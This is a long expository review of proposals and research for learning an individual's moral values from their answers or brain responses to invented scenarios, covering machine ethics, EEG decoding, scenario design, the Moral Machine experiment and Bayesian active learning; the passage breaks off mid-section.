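# Learning a person's moral values by trial and error from their responses to invented scenarios

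## The idea and the concepts it rests on

The idea is that a computer could learn one person's moral values by trial and error. The computer invents moral situations, shows them to the person one at a time, and uses the responses to decide what to show next. The responses may be deliberate answers or involuntary brain signals. The idea draws on machine ethics (the study of how to give artificial systems moral capacities), machine learning, and research into brain-computer interfaces, which turn recordings of brain activity into input for a machine.

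A man in his eighties, for example, might live alone with a care robot whose software has no information yet about how he weighs his independence against his safety. The software shows him a scenario, which is an invented situation that raises a moral question. In this one, a woman of his age has sat motionless in her armchair for an hour, and her robot telephones her son without asking her. The software then records the man's response. He might give an explicit answer by pressing a button marked "wrong", or he might do nothing while electrodes on his scalp pick up the brain activity that follows the last words, which is an implicit response. The software uses the response to revise its value model, the stored estimate of what he holds to be right, wrong or important. It then repeats the process with another scenario, preferably one for which the model gives no clear prediction.

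As an example with made-up figures, suppose the model allows for only two sorts of people, independence-minded and safety-minded, and gives each a starting probability of 0.5. Suppose also that 80 percent of independence-minded people would object to the phone call, compared with 30 percent of safety-minded people. If the man presses "wrong", Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) raises the probability that he is independence-minded from 0.5 to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. If the button is replaced with a brain decoder that is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not he objects, a report of "objects" raises the probability only to about 0.60. If the decoder is right half the time, the probability stays at 0.5, no matter how many scenarios the man responds to.

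### Moral rules and moral cases

The loop belongs to one side of an older disagreement about how to build a machine that takes moral considerations into account. On the other side is the rule-based or "top-down" approach, in which programmers write a moral principle into the software and the software derives verdicts from it. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, gives the form of the inference: an action is right if and only if it has a certain feature, this action has the feature, so this action is right. Her example is Jeremy, a program that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The user enters the possible actions and the people each would affect, then estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person, from 2 down to −2, and how likely it is (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). Jeremy then computes which action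 has the best balance of pleasure over suffering.

The arithmetic is transparent, but somebody has to choose the principle, and neither philosophers nor the public agree on one. Almost any new fact about a situation might also change what one ought to do, and no finite list of rules separates the relevant facts from the rest. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, thinks rules may still cover a narrow domain well enough despite this problem.

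Case-based or "bottom-up" machine morality uses a learning algorithm to find the pattern in moral judgments about particular situations. The best-known source of such judgments is probably the Moral Machine project, which collected the public's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. The approach needs a large number of judgments, and it can be very hard to explain the machine's decisions.

The two approaches are easier to combine than their labels suggest. In later work the Andersons scored the options in medical dilemmas against three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and understands the risk. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy and −1 for each of the other duties, while continuing to press the patient scores −1 for autonomy and +1 for each of the others. A program derived a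 general rule from only four of the 18 such profiles, and the rule gave the correct verdict on the other 14. A verdict counted as correct if it agreed with the intuitions of ethics experts. Misselhorn objects to this standard because she doubts that anyone has the expertise to settle such questions for a competent adult. The finished rule also treats every patient alike, whatever that patient cares about.

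Misselhorn's own design is a hybrid. Interviews with people who need care supply the list of values that matter (health, privacy, autonomy and so on), and the system learns how its user ranks them. During a training phase, it presents scenarios in which these values conflict, the user chooses among options, and the system builds a "moral value profile" from the choices. It keeps adjusting the profile in daily use as the user judges its decisions. She calls the result a moral avatar, an extension of the user's own moral character. The design already includes most of the trial-and-error loop, without brain recording. It was still a plan in 2019, when she wrote that nobody had yet carried out such an approach.

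### One person before humanity

Value alignment usually aims to make the goals of AI systems agree with the values of people in general. Learning a single person's values seems a more modest aim, and Yampolskiy (2019) argues for it in *Personal Universes*. He divides value alignment into three tasks: extracting values from individual people, combining them in a way acceptable to all, and building a system that acts on the combination. He considers the second task the hardest, and probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he proposes to skip it. A future superintelligence would give each person a simulated universe and fit it to that one inhabitant. He adds that such a system should be less complex overall and therefore easier to design and safeguard.

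Yampolskiy's proposal gives the loop only limited support. He lists several ways of extracting values, including brain scanning, but assumes that one of them will work, and extracting values is the loop's whole purpose. His solution also removes conflict between people by giving them separate worlds, whereas a care robot has to act in a world that its user shares with nurses, neighbours and a son who may not want to be telephoned. His proposal is still relevant to the loop in one respect, because anyone who hopes to combine people's values first needs a way to find out what they are.

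### The brain response as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Nobody has to tell it which action was right. The reward is easy to define for a board game, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0, but for moral conduct somebody has to keep supplying the number for as long as the learning goes on.

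Andreeßen (2023), in *Towards real-world applicability of Neuroadaptive Technologies*, proposed that a machine learn a person's moral values from feedback taken from their brain. Her dissertation is mainly about brain-computer interfaces, but its fifth chapter covers morality. She starts with the philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues, who held that people acquire morality mostly through "experience, trial and error" and suggested that a machine might go through a kind of simulated childhood. This childhood would include both education and experience. Methods for the education already exist, such as Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison's Quixote program, which converts stories about acceptable behaviour into a reward for a learning agent. The experience would require an endless supply of new feedback from people, which nobody knew how to collect in everyday life.

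The obvious way to learn a person's moral values is to ask them. In 2017 Dobrovsky and colleagues had participants watch intelligent systems act in a serious game and rate the actions by pressing buttons, and the ratings went into the reward. Andreeßen finds this cumbersome for the observer, slow to produce large amounts of data, and prone to error when a lot is going on. She also thinks it may spoil the measurement, because stopping to communicate a moral evaluation takes a person's attention away from the situation that prompted it. An interface that read the evaluation from brain activity would avoid these problems. Its output would serve as the reward, and over time the machine would build a representation of its user's values.

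The complaint about interference has force if the aim is to learn a person's spontaneous response, but the pause that the button imposes may be an advantage if the aim is to learn what they think on reflection. Misselhorn leans towards the second view. She grants that taking users explicitly through scenarios is "somewhat cumbersome", but says it exercises their moral capacities, while a system that infers their values from behaviour may violate some of those values, such as privacy, by collecting the data.

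In Andreeßen's proposal, the user responds to what the machine actually does and to its surroundings. The invented scenarios come from Misselhorn, who suggested in passing that emotion-recognition software might one day classify users' evaluations of them. The full learning loop combines the two proposals. Andreeßen's attempt to detect moral evaluation in single brain responses did no better than chance.

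### What the electrodes pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences between points on the scalp. They range from about 1 to 100 millionths of a volt, and each reflects the combined activity of many nerve cells, since a single cell's signal is far too weak to detect through the skull. EEG tracks changes from one millisecond to the next but shows only roughly where in the brain they arise. The electrodes also pick up voltages from blinks, the heartbeat and jaw muscles, which are generally larger than those from the brain.

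When someone hears a tone or reads a word, the brain's response adds a small wave to the EEG recording, called the event-related potential (ERP). Unrelated activity tends to hide this wave in any single stretch of the recording, so researchers present many events of the same type, line up the recordings and average them. The unrelated activity swings up as often as down, so it mostly cancels, and the wave that follows the event remains. If the noise is independent between presentations, it shrinks with the square root of the number of presentations, so averaging 100 of them reduces it to a tenth. Peaks in the averaged wave are named for their direction and timing. For example, the P300 is a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after an event, and it appears when a relevant tone interrupts a series of identical, irrelevant ones.

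Averaging across trials works for finding out how brains respond to moral violations in general. It is of little use to a loop that needs a result from this participant about this scenario, because it would require repeating the story many times, and nobody reads a story the same way the hundredth time as the first. The loop needs single-trial decoding, which classifies the response to one event. A common method, which Andreeßen used, takes the EEG just after the event, averages the voltage at each electrode within successive 50-millisecond windows, and treats the resulting numbers as a point in a high-dimensional space. An algorithm places a flat boundary between the points of the two classes, then classifies a new response as "objectionable" or "neutral" according to the side on which it lands.

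To place that boundary, the algorithm needs examples whose class is already known. Such examples are easy to get for some mental states. Parra and colleagues, whose 2003 experiment Andreeßen reviews, told participants when they had made a mistake in a visual task and decoded the brain's response to the error on single trials with an average accuracy of 89 percent. For a moral evaluation, the researcher must either assume what the participant thinks or ask. Asking means that the implicit method starts from explicit answers and can hardly be more trustworthy than they are.

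Brain-computer interfaces can be active, reactive or passive, depending on what the user must do. With an active interface, the user deliberately produces a signal, for example by imagining a hand movement to steer a wheelchair. With a reactive interface, the user attends to a chosen stimulus, such as one letter among many flashing letters, and the interface detects the response. A passive interface monitors states that arise without the user trying to control it, such as a student's mental workload during a maths exercise, and lets a program adapt to them. An implicit moral response would be passive input, if anyone could decode it.

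### Probing instead of waiting

A passive interface that only monitors has to wait for something informative to happen. Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the learner picks its own examples or questions, usually those it is least certain about, and so needs fewer of them. Cognitive probing combines monitoring with active learning. In the definition Laurens Krol, Pim Haselager and Thorsten Zander published in 2020, the computer repeatedly causes events in order to learn from the person's implicit brain responses, stores what it has learned in a model of that person, and uses the model to choose the next event. A disc jockey does something similar when he plays a track, watches how the crowd responds and chooses the next track accordingly, without asking the dancers anything.

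The system's goal differs from a disc jockey's. A disc jockey wants a full dance floor, so the crowd's response is a reward in the reinforcement-learning sense. A system that wants to learn about a person's moral values should often present the scenario whose response it cannot predict, even if the person dislikes it. If it sought approval instead, it would soon show the participant only scenarios that he finds agreeable.

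DFG's *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing* is the final report of the publicly funded German project in which the definition arose. It presents probing as a way for computers to increase their autonomy, and it stresses the ethical problems. It also states that the project decoded "subjective value judgements" from brain activity without the person's awareness. However, the experiment in the project's list of publications is about controlling a cursor, and judging whether a cursor has moved the right way is very different from making a moral judgement, such as whether a promise may be broken.

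A small group of people is behind this work. Zander supervised Andreeßen's dissertation, and Krol is a co-founder and the research director of Zander Labs, which develops passive brain-computer interfaces, according to NAT26 (2026), the programme of a conference on neuroadaptive technology. These ties are a reason to look for independent results on claims about what the technology can do, but not to distrust the definition.

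### Reactions, opinions, values and considered judgements

Much of the idea's appeal comes from treating four different things as if they were the same. Suppose the electrodes register a marked deflection shortly after the man reads about the robot's phone call. That deflection is a reaction, and moral objection, surprise or a memory of his own son may have caused it.

A moral opinion has a content that a reaction lacks, such as that the robot in a scenario was wrong to telephone. A person might hold that opinion calmly, having made up their mind about such things years ago, and electrodes may then detect little.

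A value explains many opinions at once. Suppose he also objects to a camera in the bedroom and to software that forwards his blood pressure to a clinic. A strong concern for privacy would account for all of these opinions, but so would a general distrust of machines. No single response could distinguish between the two explanations, however accurately it was decoded, so the choice of the next scenario matters. A version in which a neighbour rather than a machine makes the phone call would help to tell them apart.

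A considered judgement is the opinion a person would stand by after thinking it over in good conditions for judging. A sincere opinion can fall short of this. Misselhorn mentions old people who believe they do not deserve certain treatments because they feel useless to society. A value model could predict every answer such a person gives and still contain nothing the person would endorse after an honest conversation. This is why she wants designers to talk with the people concerned as well as record their views.

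The idea raises two questions. The first is whether anyone can read the signal from one person, one scenario at a time, well enough to update the value model. The second is whether the signal would show brief surprise, an opinion, or something the person would stand by. Reading the signal well would not settle the second question, since even a perfect detector of moral objection would show only that the person objected to that story at that moment. Failing to read it would not rule out the whole idea either, because Misselhorn's version needs only a screen and a user willing to answer.

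## How scenarios are invented to raise a moral question

If an old man objects to a robot's phone call, that answer alone cannot show whether he values privacy or distrusts machines. Psychologists who study moral judgement address this problem by choosing the features of a scenario that might matter morally, varying each one independently, and keeping the rest of the story the same. If the answer changes, the feature they varied is the likely cause.

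Suppose a designer varies three features of the phone-call story, each with two values: who makes the call (robot or neighbour), whether the woman has said she wants no such calls, and whether she turns out to be ill. This gives eight versions. The designer can compare the four in which she refused such calls with the four in which she did not, because both sets contain the same mix of callers and outcomes. If the robot always called against her wishes and the neighbour always had her permission, the designer couldn't tell whether the caller or the permission mattered, however many people answered. The number of versions doubles with each added feature, so ten such features would give 1,024.

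Changing one feature of a scenario while keeping the rest constant is hard, because a neighbour differs from a robot in many ways besides being human. According to the review *To kill or not to kill*, Christensen and colleagues built a set of moral dilemmas around four features: whether the agent uses personal force, who benefits, whether the harm is avoidable, and whether the agent intends it. They also controlled the word count, the framing, the number of people involved and whether others would learn of the act.

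Background details can affect how people respond to a scenario. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* (Conway, Dawtry and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies, with 1,116 participants, that varied whether the person to be sacrificed was guilty or innocent. Participants were less inclined to reject harm when the victim was guilty, but their inclination to seek the best overall outcome did not change. If a scenario leaves such a detail open, participants may make different assumptions about it, and the designer may mistake these for different values.

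The best-known scenario in the field, the trolley dilemma, breaks the rule of independent variation. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the participant can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Pulling the lever produces the better outcome, but it also breaks a norm against killing and requires an action. A participant who refuses may be following the norm or may just prefer not to act. *Beyond Trolleyology* criticises the dilemma for this and favours the CNI model, which separately estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and general preference for inaction. This requires additional scenarios that combine these factors differently, such as one where acting would break the norm and also do more harm than good.

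### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website varied features independently on a far larger scale. It showed users a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

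The scenarios varied nine factors. Six described the characters: species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the car had to choose between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians, and which group would survive if the car did nothing. A program generated the scenarios in sessions of 13. One scenario was entirely random, and the other 12 included two focused on each of the six character factors. The program set the other three factors at random in every scenario. With about 26 million possible scenarios, a user was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

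Awad and his co-authors estimated the effect of each factor by conjoint analysis, which measures how much each attribute contributes to choices between options that differ in several ways. For age, the estimate is the probability that users spared the young characters minus the probability that they spared the old ones, averaged over all other attributes. The program set those attributes at random, so the comparison is fair: young characters were no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally, for example. The difference was 0.49, which means that users who had to choose between a young group and an old one spared the young roughly 75 percent of the time.

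The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users showed only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. About 493,000 users also completed a survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1, and none reversed a preference. Preferences varied more between countries. The preference for sparing the young, for example, was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

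The users chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. The scenarios also specified exactly who would die and what sort of person each character was, which is information no real car would have. For learning one person's values, however, the bigger limitation is that these effects are averages. An effect near zero could mean that nobody cares about a factor, or that half the users care strongly in one direction and half in the other. A user's age or religion would hardly help identify which group they belonged to, and a 13-scenario session included only two scenarios that focused on any one character factor.

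### Opinions that the buttons leave out

Users of the Moral Machine had to choose who should die, so they could not answer that the car should ignore gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this limit affected people's answers, using participants from the United States and Britain. They gave 1,129 participants a forced choice like the Moral Machine's and offered another 1,223 the additional option of treating both groups equally. In the forced choice between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but 97.9 percent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other factor they tested except the number of lives.

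In a reply printed with the criticism, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording. The first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described it just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem and run a second study in which the third option also mentioned killing. Support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6 percent of participants still wanted the car to ignore gender.

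The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, users could open a page with one slider per factor and move each slider towards one group or the other, or leave it in the middle to express indifference. The preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people who crossed legally remained strong. The only clear exception was social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but mostly set the slider to equal treatment. The forced choice therefore seems to have given the wrong impression about status. The two sides' results on age still conflict, because about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally.

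The sliders are also a rough test of whether a site can learn one person's values from a few answers. Each slider started at the site's estimate of that user's preference, based on the scenarios they had just completed. More than 99 percent of users who saw the page moved at least one slider, and roughly a third moved even the least-adjusted one. Some probably moved sliders just because they could, and the starting estimate was crude. Still, a system that offers only two buttons might store a preference that the participant would reject on seeing it written down.

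### Text, pictures, video and simulation

The format of a scenario also affects what the answer can show. Text is easy to produce and control, because a designer can change a single word and leave the rest alone. The designer can also put the morally important word at the end of a sentence, which helps when recording brain responses, because these must be timed from a definite starting point. But participants have to imagine everything the text leaves out. Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) directly tested what the story contributes in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*. Their 334 participants answered questions such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, either after reading a full story or without one.

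Pictures work across languages. The Moral Machine showed its characters as drawings with an optional written description, and Awad and colleagues found the same three clusters of countries when they included only participants who had relied on the pictures. But an illustrator usually has to choose a character's age and sex, which a writer can leave open by saying "a passenger", and that choice may influence the answer. Video adds tone of voice and the order in which events unfold, but it also brings in the actors' looks and manner, so if the same actor plays the liar in every clip, participants may be responding to the actor rather than the lying.

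A driving simulation lets participants act instead of saying what ought to be done. In *Decoding Moral and Non-moral Mental States*, Riascos-Salas, Villota and colleagues propose an EEG experiment modelled on the Moral Machine, in which participants either drive or watch from the passenger seat. Comparing the two roles could help separate the response to making a decision from the response to watching someone else make one. But the moral scenes involve sacrificing pedestrians and the non-moral scenes involve choosing a route, so they also differ in danger and violence. A decoder could use those differences to tell the scenes apart without detecting anything moral.

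Virtual reality surrounds the participant with the scene, and researchers often assume that this makes behaviour more lifelike. Patil and colleagues (2014) and Francis and colleagues (2016) compared virtual dilemmas with written ones. According to *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), participants in both studies were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than on paper. The format therefore affects people's choices, but these results can't show which format is closer to real life, because neither study included a real case for comparison. A headset may also add time pressure, physical movement and novelty, any of which might account for some of the difference.

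### Scenarios chosen by a language model

A loop that runs for months would need more scenarios than a researcher could write by hand. Language models are an obvious source, and they might also help decide which scenarios are worth showing. Deng, Wang and colleagues started from the idea that dilemmas which are hard for a model are also hard for people (*When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, AAAI 2026). If so, researchers could use a model to find the scenarios that divide people, without having to ask people first.

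The researchers took 600 scenarios from DailyDilemmas, an existing collection of everyday moral problems, and recruited 200 participants, who each answered 300 yes-or-no questions. Ten of these were attention checks, with answers that nearly everyone would agree on. The large language model DeepSeek-V3 answered the same 600 scenarios. It tended to answer very confidently, and large differences in its confidence between scenarios did not correspond to similarly large differences in how divided people were.

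Deng and colleagues then trained a smaller language model, BERT, on the answers of 120 participants, and made a personal model for each participant by training a copy further on that person's answers. The group model's uncertainty had almost no correlation with human disagreement (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was higher for the personal models, at 0.13, but still very weak. The personal models predicted an individual's yes-or-no answers correctly 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for the group model. Guessing would be right about half the time if yes and no were equally common.

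The second part of the experiment was more successful. For each pair of participants, the researchers selected scenarios on which the two people's personal models predicted opposite answers. The pair disagreed on 43 percent of these, compared with 37 percent when a model without this training selected the scenarios. When they disagreed, each person took the side their own model had predicted in 77 percent of cases, up from 48 percent. Both people therefore answered as predicted on about 33 percent of the selected scenarios, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had answered at random.

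The original idea therefore fails for a model that knows nothing about the participants, and training on their answers helps only a little. A model of the particular person did help, and a system also needs one to choose a scenario that will reveal something new about that person. The phrase "manipulating human behavior" in the title is too strong, because choosing questions on which two people are likely to differ brings out a disagreement without necessarily changing anyone's mind.

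The paper's second idea is to look for scenarios on which ethical theories conflict. A language model scored both options in each scenario from five ethical perspectives, including duty, consequences and care, and Deng and colleagues measured how far the scores diverged. The average divergence was 0.0205 for scenarios on which they expected people to agree and 0.0245 for those on which they expected the most disagreement. The spread within each group was about two to three times that difference, so the measure would be a poor guide to any single scenario.

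All of these scenarios already existed. Deng and colleagues suggest that future systems could generate personalised ones, and a language model could quickly write a thousand versions of the phone-call story. But a model that replaces the robot with a neighbour may also make the neighbour kinder, the woman frailer or the story longer. Someone would have to check that only the intended feature had changed, and preferably test the versions on people, before using a person's answers to them to update a value model.

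### Real mice, real people and real money

Participants know that nobody will get hurt in an invented scenario, however carefully it is designed. Bostyn and colleagues tested whether this matters by turning the trolley dilemma into a real decision. Students first read ten written dilemmas and rated how morally appropriate it would be to harm one person to save more. One or two weeks later, each student came to a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. Although no mouse was ever shocked, the experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse.

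Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16 percent did not press the button. Among 83 others who only read a description of the same situation, 34 percent said they would not press it. Students who had approved more strongly of sacrificing one for many in the written dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined mouse case (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship). For the real cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. However, among students who faced the real cages, those who had approved more strongly of such sacrifices pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable.

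It is unclear how real the decision felt to the students. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they gave an average of 55 percent, although only 12 said they had been certain. Removing the sceptics did not change the results. The two measurements also differ, because the written dilemmas measured what people judged morally appropriate while the cages measured what they did, and someone can think an act is right but be unable to do it.

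The statistical evidence for this contrast is weaker than it appears. A relationship that is significant in one group but not in another may still be equally strong in both. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that the original analysis had not directly compared its strength in the two groups, and they found no significant difference when they did. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point but replied that the combined sample was too small for the comparison, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The mouse study is therefore better evidence that people choose differently in real and imagined cases than that imagined answers predict nothing about real choices.

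Later work has found a link between people's answers to written dilemmas and their real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a preprint, Bostyn's team gave 794 participants a choice between letting two people receive painful electric shocks and shocking a third person instead. This time the shocks were real. According to the preprint, answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted the choices, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

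In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. His 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. He varied the number of bonuses on each track across 15 scenarios, including some in which pulling the lever would destroy money and save none. That choice is hard to defend on any moral view, so these scenarios could reveal carelessness or spite that the classic dilemma would not. Participants who had consistently minimised losses in the hypothetical dilemmas were more likely to do so with real money, and those who had let more people die by doing nothing were more likely to let more money be lost in the same way. There was weaker evidence of the same consistency in harmful actions. The link between choices made years apart suggests that the answers reflect something stable,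 although losing a dollar is far less serious than dying.

Self-interest can widen the gap between imagined and real behaviour. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when they imagined it. Participants in the mouse dilemma had nothing to gain, so that experiment could not have shown this effect.

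The human-shock study also raises a problem for any system that presents scenarios in sequence. Participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that the first decision gave no information about the second. A system that treated the two answers as independent measurements of a fixed value would classify these people as inconsistent, even though many were following a principle of fairness that depended on what had already happened. Others gave reasons that the researchers had not built into the scenario. One thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and another did not want to be responsible for changing what fate had arranged.

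### What imagined cases can still show

Hypothetical answers may be good evidence of moral opinion even if they predict behaviour only modestly. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that few people ever face a trolley-like decision but everyone judges those who do, and hypothetical cases can reveal those judgements. In another reply to the mouse study, Plunkett and Greene said that trolley dilemmas serve mainly to show how judgement works within a person, for example why someone might approve of pulling a lever but not of pushing a man off a footbridge. Bostyn and Roets agreed that such dilemmas can be valuable even if they do not predict what people do.

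This defence suits a system meant to learn what its user considers right. A man may believe that his son should hear the truth about his health and still lie to him on the phone, and a robot that learned from the lie would learn the wrong thing. But the defence doesn't cover two other problems, which Bostyn and colleagues suggest as possible explanations for their results. People may misjudge an imagined case because they have never experienced anything like it, or they may give an answer that makes them look good. The better test for a care robot would be whether its user still approves when it actually makes the phone call, and Misselhorn's design allows for that.

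Even a sincere answer does not show which principle the person followed. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, published in December 2025, criticises classifying "do something" as utilitarian (aimed at the best overall outcome) and "do nothing" as deontological (based on duties such as not harming). Using these labels assumes the very theory about the mental processes behind the answers that the experiments are supposed to test. The participants who gave fairness or fate as their reason would fit neither label well.

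Such scenarios may also leave out much of morality. In a comment on Conway's contribution to *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Guy Kahane argues that the moral dilemmas people care about go far beyond trolley cases. Bostyn and Roets think the structure of trolley cases is more common than it looks, since even a white lie involves actively doing wrong for a greater good. They may be right, but a person's view on runaway trolleys is unlikely to reveal much about how they weigh loyalty to a friend or a sick parent's wish to stay at home.

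*Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* (2025) replaces life-and-death choices with realistic situations in which self-interest conflicts with the interests of others. In many of these, the right choice is fairly clear but hard to act on, so they may measure willpower or honesty about oneself more than moral opinion. A project described by the John Templeton Foundation plans to collect decisions in hundreds of naturalistic dilemmas, each labelled with its morally relevant features, and to combine these decisions with audio journals and questionnaires about values.

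Labelling the features of each story matters because everyday stories are harder to control than trolley scenes. A trolley scene has so few details that a designer can change one at a time, whereas a story about a sick parent may involve money, guilt, old quarrels and a sister who lives nearer. With hundreds of well-labelled stories, a statistical model might estimate how much each feature influences the answers. However, a single participant will answer only a limited number of stories before getting tired or bored.

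## Building a model of a person's values from their answers

Each participant will answer only a limited number of scenarios, so a system has to learn as much as it can from each answer. It needs a value model that uses past answers to predict responses to new scenarios, and a rule for choosing what to ask next. Researchers have developed both mainly with explicit answers, such as choices and ratings. A brain decoder would probably need such answers for its training anyway.

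Much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers, centred on Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University, and from one moral problem, in which the participant decides which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

### Weights as a value model

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, described each patient by a few features, such as the years of life the patient would gain, the number of dependents and the number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. The standard way to model choices between such patients builds on work that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every feature gets a weight. To compare patients A and B, the model takes the difference between them on each feature, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results:

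s = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

The probability that the participant chooses A is a logistic function of this sum, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In a made-up example, the weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.4 for each child. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, while patient B would gain 10 years and has two. The weighted sum of the differences is 0.1 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, so the model gives a 55 percent probability that the participant will choose A. If B had no children, the sum would be 1.0 and the probability 73 percent.

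The weights are the value model. Their ratio gives the participant's trade-offs, so in this example one child counts for as much as four years of life. Their overall size reflects how consistently the participant applies those trade-offs. Doubling both weights would still make a child worth four years, but it would raise the 73 percent to 88 percent. Small weights can therefore mean either that the participant cares little about any of the features or that they care a great deal but answer erratically.

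The model doesn't assume that the participant is a utilitarian, even though it adds up weighted features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that these features can include a patient's past misbehaviour, which matters to some people whatever the outcome.

### What an answer is worth

With only a few answers, many sets of weights fit about equally well. A Bayesian system therefore keeps a probability for every set of weights it considers. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply each set's probability by how likely the answer would be if those weights were correct, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

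The system can use the same probabilities to choose the next question. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, and a choice between two equally likely possibilities has one bit of uncertainty. A question's expected information gain is how much its answer will reduce uncertainty about the participant on average. It equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the system already knew which hypothesis about the participant was true.

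Suppose the system considers two equally likely hypotheses about a participant. Under "counts lives only", he approves of whatever saves the most people. Under "never kills as a means", he accepts a death that is a side effect of saving others but rejects using someone's death to save them. The system could ask whether he would pull the lever in the trolley dilemma. The death on the side track does nothing to save the five, so both hypotheses predict "yes", each with a probability of 90 percent to allow for slips and second thoughts. Whatever he answers, the hypotheses remain equally likely, so the question yields 0 bits of information about which is correct.

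The system could instead ask whether he would push a man off a footbridge so that the man's body stops the trolley. "Counts lives only" still gives "yes" a 90 percent probability, but "never kills as a means" gives it only 10 percent. Before he answers, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the system knew which hypothesis was true, 0.47 bits would remain, because one answer in ten goes against the prediction, so the question yields 0.53 bits. If he says "no", the probability of "never kills as a means" rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. Another story of the same kind would then yield only 0.21 bits, because "no" is already the likely answer. These figures assume that the system reads his answer correctly, and a noisy brain decoder would lower them.

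A question can have an unpredictable answer and still be useless. If both hypotheses gave "yes" a probability of 50 percent, the system couldn't predict the participant's answer and would learn nothing about him from it. Some active-learning methods still pick the scenario whose answer is hardest for the current model to predict. A Bayesian method called BALD, one of two that Keswani and colleagues tested, instead picks the scenario with the largest information gain.

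*VISTA* (2026) describes a system that has to predict a user's answers to certain target questions. It scores each survey question by how much the answer should reveal about those targets, rather than about the user's values in general. By this standard, the footbridge question would be useless for a machine that only had to divert trolleys, since both hypotheses predict the same answer about diverting them. This kind of scoring would suit a care robot, which needs its user's views on phone calls and cameras but not on organ donation. The system stops asking when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best score at the start, so some users get more questions than others.

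### Learning from moral ratings

A system can also learn from ratings of single actions. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) uses a multi-armed bandit to do this by trial and error. In a multi-armed bandit, a program repeatedly picks one of several actions without knowing in advance which brings the highest reward.

The actions were 50 short descriptions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". The researchers recruited 400 people through the survey site Prolific. Half rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, such as morality, honesty or fairness, with 20 people per scale. The other half judged how similar pairs of actions were. An action's reward was its average rating plus a little random noise.

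In the learning phase, the program had 1,000 turns, and on each turn it chose from ten actions drawn at random from 25 of the actions. It used Thompson sampling, drawing one plausible set of ratings from its current estimates and taking the best action according to that set. It therefore occasionally tried actions with uncertain ratings, but did so less as the evidence accumulated. In the test phase, it chose among the 25 actions it had never tried, with no further learning.

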